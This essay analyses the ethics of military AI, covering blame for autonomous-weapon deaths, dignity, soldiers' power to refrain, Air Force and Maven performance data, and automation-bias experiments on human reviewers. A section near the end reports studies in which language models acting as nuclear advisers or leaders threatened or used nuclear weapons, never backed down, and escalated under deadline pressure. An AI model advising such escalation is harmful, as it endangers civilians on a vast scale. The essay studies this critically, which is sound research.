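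The second attack involved a more autonomous weapon, but responsibility for it may be easier to assign. On 6 July, a Russian drone killed three civilians running for shelter in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Moffett says the drones in this attack were completely beyond their operators' control. They used algorithms trained to find fuel canisters, and one went off course. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

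In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because a person decided to target gas tanks, chose the petrol station and decided when to fire. Those choices matter more for blame than the drone's lack of a radio link. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime. If so, investigators should look for whoever chose that category, and that person could not use the drone's autonomy as a defence.

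### Commanders, states and integrators

The law offers two ways to hold somebody responsible for such a death. The first is command responsibility, which in international criminal law makes commanders guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and software cannot form criminal intent. The second is to hold the commander directly at fault for choosing to use the weapon. But the war crime of attacking civilians normally requires intent, which a commander who merely trusted the software too much will usually lack.

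State responsibility avoids the problem of intent because a state answers for what its armed forces do, whatever the people involved were thinking. Pacholska illustrates this with a second version of the villagers' case, in which a fully autonomous system fires without human confirmation of the target. The commander acted unlawfully by using a system that did not do everything feasible to verify its target. Because the commander is an organ of the state, the state is responsible, and nobody has to prove that the commander was criminally culpable.

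This route still requires that the commander acted wrongly, so the commander could face disciplinary or even criminal charges. Pacholska finds that unfair if the weapon had passed its legal review, was very hard to understand, and malfunctioned in conditions much like those of its tests. Pacholska therefore suggests treating such a weapon as an agent of the state, only for the purpose of making the state directly responsible for it. No state has tried this, although special rules already make states responsible for some other objects, such as those they launch into space.

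The proposal would give victims somebody to claim against, but in practice states often compensate the families of civilians they have killed without admitting legal responsibility, and very few tribunals have had the power to rule on a state's violations of IHL. The proposal would also not satisfy someone who accepts Sparrow's first premise and wants a person to answer for each wrongful death. I am not sure this demand is always reasonable. Where no individual did anything wrong, a public admission and compensation from the state may be all that justice requires.

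Insisting on human involvement can itself cause injustice by leaving the nearest operator to absorb the blame, in the same "moral crumple zone" as the analyst with the list of 40 buildings. Madeleine Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, except that the car's protects the people inside, while the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it. If a ministry responded to the responsibility gap by requiring a signature on every attack, it would always have someone to blame, but blaming the signatory would be fair only if they had real power to refuse.

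Discussions of blame also tend to leave out the people who fit a system into the organisation that uses it. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) call them integrators and distinguish them from the developers who build the software and the users who act on its output. They include project managers, lawyers and experts on how people work with machines. Integrators go unnoticed as long as they do their job well, which includes explaining to developers what users need, and to users what the output means and when not to rely on it.

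In one of the paper's examples, the Japanese navy reused codewords during the Second World War, which helped American codebreakers discover its plan to attack Midway. Müller and colleagues argue that cryptography usually fails because of how people use it, not because of the mathematics, and that better integration, including training, might have prevented this mistake.

The paper is about decisions to go to war, but its point also applies to targeting. At Minab, the danger came from an old entry on a target list. An integrator might have made the software display the age of each entry, or block a strike until somebody had checked the old ones. It is not publicly known whether anyone at the Pentagon had that job.

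Naming integrators as responsible would not be enough. Müller and colleagues warn that powerful users can overrule integrators or dismiss those who are outside consultants, and that differences in rank can keep integrators silent about risks. If a ministry made integrators answerable for a system but gave them no power to delay its introduction, it would create another crumple zone.

### Dignity and the process that kills

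The dignity argument holds that people have a worth which anyone who kills them must at least be able to recognise. On this view, a machine cannot recognise that worth, so a machine that decides to kill someone wrongs them, even if they are a lawful target. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) distinguishes this from a related argument about human reason. Peter Asaro, for example, holds that justice depends on human judgement and so cannot be handed over to an automated process.

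Artillery is a problem for both versions, because gunners usually cannot see the people they kill, let alone recognise anything about them. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler describes how technology has steadily separated those who use force from those who suffer it, from artillery through strategic bombing to precision missiles. Filler thinks AI speeds this up without changing the moral structure of war. Gunners know there are people under the shells, but that does not distinguish them from an officer who sends out a drone to hunt soldiers, because the officer also knows the targets are people.

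Mines are an even harder case for the dignity argument, which doesn't explain why we judge anti-tank and anti-personnel mines so differently. Sparrow has called for a ban on autonomous weapons but finds it difficult to worry much about modern anti-tank mines. Some can distinguish an armoured vehicle from a tractor, and some count vehicles so that a whole column is inside the minefield before the first explosion. They still kill the crew by a process that cannot recognise a person. Anti-personnel mines do the same, and most states have banned them, but mainly because they go on maiming civilians for years after a war.

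Suppose a soldier has a card with six signs of hostility and orders to shoot anyone who shows five of them. The soldier could recognise the person in the gunsight as a fellow human being, but may only be counting signs. It is hard to see what the victim gains from having a human do the counting. Shany and Shereshevsky similarly ask what morally distinguishes a soldier's decision from that of programmers who enable a weapon to carry out a lawful attack. The distinction is even less clear if the soldier is firing at coordinates from a distant headquarters that uses AI.

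Some critics of autonomous weapons would accept that the card is objectionable too. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, place these weapons in a long history of systematic killing. They argue that when killing becomes a technical process, those who run it have an incentive to devalue their targets, and their own capacity for moral judgement suffers. This position is consistent, but it is an objection to certain procedures, whoever carries them out, so it no longer gives us a reason to prefer a human to a machine when the human would follow the same procedure.

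Wilson (2025), in *AI, war and (in)humanity*, makes a more modest and stronger version of the argument. He says that respect for humanity requires, at a minimum, that someone be able to accept responsibility for taking a life, and to know and express their reasons. An officer who orders the shelling of a ridge or the mining of a road can explain why. But if software picks one man out of thousands because of a pattern in phone records that nobody can describe, nobody can explain why he in particular was killed, even if an analyst approved his name.

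On this version, a decision-support system could violate dignity more than a simple autonomous gun does. That seems right to me, though the usual focus is on who pulls the trigger. But an opaque system might kill fewer civilians than any system whose choices people could explain. An armed force that rejected it out of respect for dignity would then have to justify that decision to the families of the additional people killed.

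### The power to refrain

Shany and Shereshevsky, two Israeli law professors, object to autonomous weapons even assuming they could follow the law better than soldiers do. They point out that IHL permits soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not oblige them to. A weapon that attacks every lawful target it finds could replace the selective use of permitted force with the constant use of all of it.

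Defenders of the human power to refrain take their main example from an episode in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous in military ethics. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell was entitled to shoot him but didn't, because a man in that state was "visibly a fellow-creature", he wrote, "and you don't feel like shooting at him". Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, said of such moments, "it's lawful, but it's awful", and argued that they would not occur on a battlefield of autonomous weapons.

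But emotion also leads soldiers to commit atrocities. Wilson, who wants to keep emotion in military decisions, acknowledges that it can lead to revenge killings and that people are capable of calculated cruelty. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that anyone who counts the lives soldiers spare out of compassion must also count the civilians they intentionally kill for lack of it. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and it would be hard to make because an army records many of its killings, while a soldier who lets someone go may never mention it. Orwell's case is also less clear-cut than it looks, because he admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards.

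Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this objection by basing their argument on choice rather than compassion. They think it matters that a soldier can hold back for any reason, even on a whim. In their view, being able to step outside the role preserves some of the soldier's humanity and lets the person targeted hope to be spared. I don't think this fully escapes the problem. They defend only the freedom to do less than the law allows, but a soldier with that freedom in practice can usually also do more.

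Wilson further replies that opaque AI may be no more predictable than people, and that emotion also produces caution and empathy, which help soldiers judge confusing situations. Renic and Schwarz's work suggests that taking emotion out of killing has its own dangers. These points make it harder to assume that a machine without emotions would be an improvement, but none of them shows that soldiers' mercy outweighs their cruelty.

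An armed force might keep much of human mercy while limiting human cruelty by requiring a person and the software to agree before an attack. The person could then spare a lawful target, and the software could block an attack on, say, a marked ambulance. This would be too slow for missile defence, but mercy isn't a concern when the target is a missile.

Commanders could also program restraint into the weapon. Armed forces often adopt rules of engagement stricter than the law, and a drone could follow them. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would be somewhat weaker against weapons that showed restraint as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build any. Programmed restraint would still differ from human restraint, because a programmer could tell a drone to spare anyone who is running away but would be unlikely to think of a man holding up his trousers.

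A less discussed problem is that a soldier's own army may oblige them to shoot even though IHL does not. Refusing a lawful order is an offence in most armed forces, so much of the power to refrain belongs to commanders. An individual soldier can often spare a target only if nobody has ordered an attack on it.

The power to refrain also depends on what the person can see. Shany and Shereshevsky think dignity gives us less reason to object to decision-support systems than to autonomous weapons, because with decision support a human still makes the choice. But our analyst with 40 buildings and 90 minutes sees roofs and risk scores, and would probably never see the equivalent of Orwell's half-dressed soldier. A right to refuse protects the people in those buildings much less if the analyst never sees anything that might prompt a refusal.

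Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument could give way if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering. They want to raise the standard of evidence that such weapons must meet, which is more defensible than claiming that no amount of evidence would be enough.

### Whether lawful weapons lead to more violence

The growth in permitted killing that Shany and Shereshevsky fear could happen even if humans still approve every strike. Moffett reports that Israel's Lavender system generated a list of some 37,000 potential human targets. The American Maven system has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day, and American forces bombed more targets in the first 100 hours of one campaign than the coalition against Islamic State did in over six months. Lavender and Maven are decision-support systems, which leave people formally free to refrain.

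Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks this is largely missing from the debate about responsible AI. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, an essay from September 2026, Schwarz, like Koch, treats responsibility as a relation between persons, but stresses that it includes the people against whom an armed force uses violence. Schwarz considers work on design and policy important, but objects that it mostly concerns whether a system complies with the law, and what is lawful may still be unethical. Schwarz would ask whether what we are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than how to make instruments of violence legally compliant.

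Schwarz worries about the commercial incentives behind military technology. A Carnegie Council podcast with Schwarz describes a new military technology sector that relies on perpetual conflict to test and improve its weapons. This is a claim about incentives, and showing that these companies make wars longer or more frequent would take much more evidence.

The question is also very hard to answer in advance. Faster targeting might end a war sooner, or it might make governments readier to start one. But the question matters even to someone who cares only about results, because a system can improve each strike and still make a war worse. Suppose new software halves the civilian deaths in an average strike but makes strikes so quick to plan that an air force carries out three times as many. Civilian deaths rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Tests of the software would still show a large improvement,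 and a lawyer might find every strike lawful.

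## The case for judging by performance

Someone who cares only about results could accept the worry about extra strikes and reply that armed forces should measure whole campaigns as well as single attacks. The most serious form of the technocentric framing holds that what matters most in war is how many people a force wrongly harms and whether it achieves its aims, and that we can measure both. Frightened and exhausted people do badly by these measures. If a system does better, anyone who decides not to use it shares responsibility for the harm it would have prevented.

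On this view, leaving a decision with people needs as much justification as giving it to a machine, because people attack the wrong targets too. Critics of military AI usually place the burden of proof on its supporters instead.

### From battlefield robots to staff work

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave the best-known early version of the argument in a 2009 book. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article based on the book, he accepts that robots will never behave perfectly in battle but is convinced that they can behave better than soldiers. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It can combine reports from many sensors quickly, and it does not get angry. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already expect. Arkin notes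 that this may have contributed to the American cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq as evidence about human conduct. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging their property, and 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

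These figures are disturbing, but Arkin had no matching figures for machines, and he listed telling combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that engineers had yet to solve. The survey also deals mostly with cruelty and attitudes, and a robot that never abuses prisoners could still mistake a farmer for a gunman. Arkin's moral conclusion in IEEE Spectrum was conditional. He wrote that if robots can follow the law better than people, there may be a "moral imperative" to use them.

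Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023), in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military*, apply similar reasoning to planning. They argue that staff officers have too much data and too little time, which makes them prone to bias. For example, aviators given a list of good helicopter positions may stick too closely to it when looking for the best one. AI could analyse terrain, test rival hypotheses or detect when a planner is drowsy. They consider it "irresponsible and unethical" to ignore such tools, because doing so might increase the risks to troops and civilians.

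Meerveld and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. They defend only decision support under human control, and they acknowledge that AI trained on past human decisions can reproduce human bias. They describe promising uses but present no trials in which AI reduced deaths. They are technocentric about planning but anthropocentric about attack. In a later note for GC REAIM, the international commission, two of them wrote that high-intensity combat demands "full human control over weapon systems" (Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*).

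Keith Dear, who runs a Fujitsu technology centre, went further at a London panel in March 2025. He said that armed forces can test an AI on the laws of war as they test a soldier, and that if the AI does better, "it becomes unethical not to delegate authority to the machine" (Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*). Schwarz replied on the same panel that replacing a human decision-maker would take extremely robust and constantly updated data, and that many of today's systems are not very good. This objection is partly about performance, and better systems could resolve that part.

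Serving commanders tend to make a narrower claim. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that humans would always decide what to shoot, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds. A report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, opens with this statement. Cooper's claim is about speed and does not imply that machines choose targets better than people do.

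### What the Air Force measured

Some of the most direct comparisons of people and software come from three experiments the US Air Force ran in 2025, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Teams of programmers built planning tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and the Air Force compared results on invented problems.

| | Task | Speed and quantity | Quality |
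|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Various, from strikes to refuelling | Staff with AI handled twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons to targets | AI: 10 plans in about 8 seconds. Staff: 3 in about 16 minutes | Officially on par with humans, but some plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3 | Plan complex operations across several domains | AI: under a minute. Staff: about 19 minutes | Best tool: 97% of plans viable. Staff: 48% |

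The first row comes from Breaking Defense, a news site. The official account of the second sprint is the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander could read 300 plans for one strike, so having that many is useful only if something reliable sorts them.

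Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that the plans from DASH-2 "weren't necessarily completely viable" (Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025)). The errors were subtle, such as one tool proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. The programmers had only two weeks, and Claude expected later versions to do better.

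The result from DASH-3 is much more striking. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that American, Canadian and British staff took part alongside seven teams of developers. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026) that the organisers deliberately put people under a lot of pressure, with unfamiliar problems and an hour to solve them. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the people often forgot or misremembered.

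Some of these handicaps make the test more realistic. Real staff also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and a tool that retains every page has a genuine advantage. Other features of the test favour the software. The company behind the best tool had cleaned every spreadsheet and rewritten the briefing in a form its program could process, which may not be possible during a battle. The simulation did not fully include weather, so people added its effects by hand. The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, not the average, and luck probably contributed to it.

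Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that producing plans is one of 13 steps towards an order a force can carry out. The experiments support the claim that people plan badly under pressure, but they contain almost no evidence about wrongful harm, because a plan can be "viable and tactically valid" and still lead to the bombing of the wrong house.

### Tempo, and a sum about wrong strikes

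The best-known figures on speed come from Maven, the Pentagon's targeting project. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, an army targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people split those decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision (20 × 3,600 ÷ 1,000).

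In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as ten times what was possible before the system. It also cites an anonymous official who credits language models with a further fivefold gain in speed.

All of this evidence measures output. A count of targets struck does not distinguish a missile store from a school, and the first day's thousand targets included the school in Minab. CSIS also says that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but offers no error rate to support the claim. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds the system, declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war.

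An error rate would be more informative, but like the average number of civilian deaths per strike, it can fall while the total rises. Suppose a headquarters without AI carries out ten strikes a day and misidentifies the target in 10 per cent of them, which makes one wrong strike a day. With AI it carries out 60 and misidentifies the target in 5 per cent, which makes three. To keep the number at one a day, the error rate would have to fall to one in 60, or about 1.7 per cent.

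A good technocentric reply is that the faster headquarters also hits 57 correct targets a day instead of nine. Suppose the enemy has 540 targets that matter and the war ends when they are gone. The slower headquarters needs 60 days and makes 60 wrong strikes, while the faster one needs about nine and a half days and makes about 28. But if the war lasts 60 days at either pace, the slower headquarters makes 60 wrong strikes and the faster one makes 180. Whether speed saves lives therefore depends on whether it ends the war sooner or just leads to more targets being struck.

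The Iranian campaign is a small piece of evidence for the second possibility. After the tenth day, the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and the original list had probably run out, so staff had to find and validate new targets. American forces kept striking beyond the original list, and by 9 April they had hit more than 13,000 targets, according to Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. One campaign can't establish that the software made the list longer, since governments extended bombing campaigns long before they had AI.

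Someone with anthropocentric views would first ask how much thought each strike received. If the headquarters has 20 hours of reviewers' time a day, each strike gets two hours at the slower pace and 20 minutes at the faster one. They would also want to know who decided to carry out 60 strikes, and whether that person expected three of them to be wrong.

Both sides should consider a third option, using the software but still carrying out only ten strikes a day. At a 5 per cent error rate, that means one wrong strike every two days. If withholding a more accurate system is irresponsible, the headquarters has a strong reason to adopt the software, but it needs a separate military reason for the other 50 strikes. People arguing publicly for military AI often treat these two reasons as one. On the London panel, the retired British general Rupert Jones described war as a race in which the side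 that decides faster will probably gain momentum even if its decisions are imperfect. His argument about winning may be correct, but it does not show that civilians will be safer.

### Knowing which strikes were wrong

These calculations require knowing which strikes hit the wrong target. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, and admitted its mistake nearly three weeks later, after journalists had investigated. Until then, a performance record would have counted the strike as a success.

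Supporters of AI cite the same strike. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, quotes a member of the Maven team who wrote that the ten civilians would be alive if Google's resistance had not delayed AI for drone cameras. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm "would never have taken that shot" and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". Both may be right about those two cases, but nobody ran the algorithm on the footage. The general claim that a machine can't be worse than a human is false. Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, although the system once spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

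Investigators could do much better than they do now, but they would need many cases. A force would need about 430 fully investigated strikes by each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, at the usual standard of statistical significance. To learn how often the software wrongly cleared an enemy, it would also have to investigate some of the targets it decided not to attack.

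After an attack, it is easier to establish what some targets were than others. Wreckage can show whether a vehicle was a tank, but whether a dead man was taking a direct part in hostilities may depend on what he was doing that morning, and any witnesses may have been killed as well. On a test range, the testers know what each target is because they put it there, so scores from the range are the most trustworthy even though its conditions are the least realistic.

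### A new theatre and an enemy who adapts

In 2021, a US Air Force general described an experimental program that had learned to recognise a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers used it to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* describes this change of angle. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a worse problem, that the program's confidence did not fall with its accuracy. Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so the 25 per cent figure is out of date, but systems still need to be tested again in each new setting.

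People also perform worse in unfamiliar conditions. The trained staff who scored 48 per cent in DASH-3 were working outside their normal duties, so a fair comparison would test both the people and the software in the new theatre.

A force can also keep measuring a system's performance after fielding it. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. This is how the technocentric approach should work. Errors are harder to detect, however, when an enemy is trying to hide them. If an enemy finds that a certain kind of decoy fools the software, the attacker may keep recording destroyed decoys as destroyed tanks, and the system will score highly despite its mistakes.

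Meerveld and Lindelauf divide military activity into 75 contexts, combining five domains, five types of operation and three levels of conflict, and argue that responsible use means something different in each. Few armed forces could collect 430 verified cases in more than a handful of them. The sky and the open sea are among the more promising contexts, because they contain fewer objects and fewer civilians. Even Sparrow (2016) wrote in *Robots and respect* that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted domains is stronger than critics had acknowledged, although he still thought something was ethically wrong with it there.

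### When nobody agrees on the right answer

Performance is hardest to score when people disagree about what counts as doing well. One example comes from Arkin's own list of human failings. In a study of the Second World War that historians have since disputed, only 15 per cent of the soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had had the chance. This was a serious failure by the standard of mission success, but someone who values the power to refrain might see some mercy in it. To score the soldiers' performance, an assessor must first decide how much an enemy soldier's life counts.

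Studies of language models as strategic advisers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the share of answers in which a model threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. We can't conclude that ERNIE gives better advice, because a threat may prevent a war or start one. Jensen and colleagues supply no correct answers because experts have none.

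They could measure consistency, though, by asking each question five times with the options shuffled. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. An adviser who changes their mind when asked the same question again is hard to rely on, whatever the right answer is. The study did not put the same questions to people, who may be inconsistent too. The language of the prompt can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

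Games have winners, so models can be compared by win rate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Against the other models, Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won no games without a deadline and three quarters of those with one. Each percentage comes from a handful of games, but a ministry that chose its adviser by win rate could have picked either model, depending on which scenarios it ran.

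No model in Payne's tournament ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Backing down might be a leader's wisest choice in a real crisis, but in the tournament it would probably have lost the game. The results also complicate Arkin's point about emotion, because they show that a system without fear can still behave very differently under pressure. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) says that language models can generate ideas "without human bias or emotion", yet the model that had seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened it with defeat.

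These studies used models that developers have since replaced with stronger ones, and most lack a human comparison. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control of nuclear decisions. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, cited by Payne, did include a human comparison. It found models more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but it doesn't settle which group was right. In 2026 the Air Force moved its sprints towards problems with "no perfect answer", and its account of the latest one (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*) contains no figures comparing people with machines.

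### A human error as an argument for human judgement

In August 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a 27-hour firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told the company commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility".

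This incident could be one of Arkin's examples, since the platoon was exhausted and expecting an attack, and each new report seemed to fit what everyone already believed. Yet *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) uses it to argue that humans should keep lethal decisions. Ramos accepts that AI might have changed the outcome by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, and that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. But in close ground combat, Ramos argues, soldiers have to infer what people intend from their behaviour and surroundings, such as whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hurt or planting a bomb. In Ramos's view, a machine that compares pixels with statistical patterns cannot do this, however much data it has.

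The incident only weakly supports that conclusion. Experienced soldiers with good communications were in full control, and their judgement failed. A human mistake is not evidence about machines, so it cannot support Ramos's claim that machines lack judgement. And if software could distinguish children playing from people planting bombs more reliably than Rangers can, it would not obviously matter that it did so by comparing pixels.

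The technocentric reading is also incomplete. Ramos recalls that every available input pointed the same way. A machine that received only the intercepts and the two sightings might well have recommended firing, and would have done so faster. It would have helped only if it had information the platoon lacked, such as reliable positions for every friendly soldier. We also don't know how many times that night Ramos correctly told someone to hold fire, so we can infer little about the human error rate from a single error.

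The story is a good example of someone answering for a decision. Within moments, the commander knew who had given the order, and 17 years later Ramos is still explaining it in public. That accountability did not help the two wounded men at the time, and a comparison of error rates would leave it out. Ramos wants software to inform the person who decides. That would have prevented the shooting only if a platoon leader 20 hours into a firefight had believed a warning on a screen over the snipers.

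## What happens when humans supervise military AI

Software that informs a human decision helps only if the person follows its advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, and people often fail to do either. Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's advice when it is wrong, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject its advice despite good evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

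Automation bias leads people either to follow a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). The experiments closest to military work have mostly measured errors of commission, but the worst targeting mistake of 2026 looks more like an error of omission.

### Friend or enemy

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst,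 whether they described it as well tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. With an AI adviser, people who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The result for the most knowledgeable group depends on rather few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

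Participants who changed their answers may also have been right to do so. In the practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who does barely better than chance has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people rely on advice than of whether they rely on it too much. It also dates from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

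Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9 per cent. Adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimated chance of following a wrong recommendation was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian.

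They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would mean that the cadets' training had reduced excessive trust without reducing excessive distrust. This second finding looks doubtful. The paper says the rounds counted were ones in which the AI contradicted the participant, and gives 516 for the cadets. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with an AI adviser in about 44 per cent of them, which makes roughly 519 rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

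The experiment also can't detect a mistake that the person and the AI share. A cadet who misidentified an aircraft, received the same wrong answer from the AI and kept it would not count as biased. Greipl worries about this kind of error, and describes an analyst who finds a disabled civilian's walk suspicious for the same reason the software flags it.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers called the adviser well tested and in 4.6 per cent when they called it unfinished. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the descriptions had no connection with how often the adviser was right, because the researchers had made the advice correct or incorrect at random. Trusting such descriptions is a good habit in an army where they are accurate, but elsewhere it is the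 habit Filler warns officers against.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The cadets took part three years after the civilians, when AI was far more familiar. They were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, although the researchers adjusted for this. And identifying aircraft in a survey, for a small amount of course credit, is very different from doing it under fire. Kahn and colleagues want to repeat the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers.

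### Advice about whether to kill

People did much worse in two experiments that gave them no way to check the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes the experiments, one in a laboratory and one online, with more than 500 participants in total. Participants briefly saw a series of aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which it showed and decide whether to attack. A robot gave them randomly generated advice.

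When the robot disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, even though the researchers had told them that the robot could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from roughly 70 per cent to about 50 per cent.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but the gap between these participants and the cadets is large. Training may explain part of it. Another likely reason is that the cadets could look at the aircraft again and compare it with the guide, while Holbrook's participants could check the machine's confident answers only against a fading memory. Reviewers may be able to do little more than agree with a machine when they have no independent information to consult.

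We learn less about supervision from studies of what soldiers want from AI. Lushenko and Sparrow (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, found that cadets preferred directing machines to taking direction from them. According to Kahn and colleagues, that survey and a 2025 experiment by Lushenko within the US military show that soldiers trust AI in theory but have conservative views on how armed forces should use and oversee it. Future officers' preference for being in charge is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would notice a bad recommendation.

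In a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People relax when a machine is nearly always right, so improving the software may make its supervisor worse at catching its remaining errors.

### One hundred recommendations

A made-up example shows how these tendencies affect the result. Suppose software recommends 100 targets and ten of them are wrong. A hurried reviewer rejects 30 per cent of the wrong ones and 5 per cent of the correct ones. The reviewer stops three mistakes, lets seven through, and rejects four or five correct targets (90 × 0.05 = 4.5).

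So the reviewer cuts the share of attacks that are mistakes from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent. But most of the reviewer's objections are wrong, because 4.5 of the 7.5 rejected targets were valid. A commander who noticed this might start to overrule the reviewer, and the three mistaken attacks the reviewer had prevented would then go ahead.

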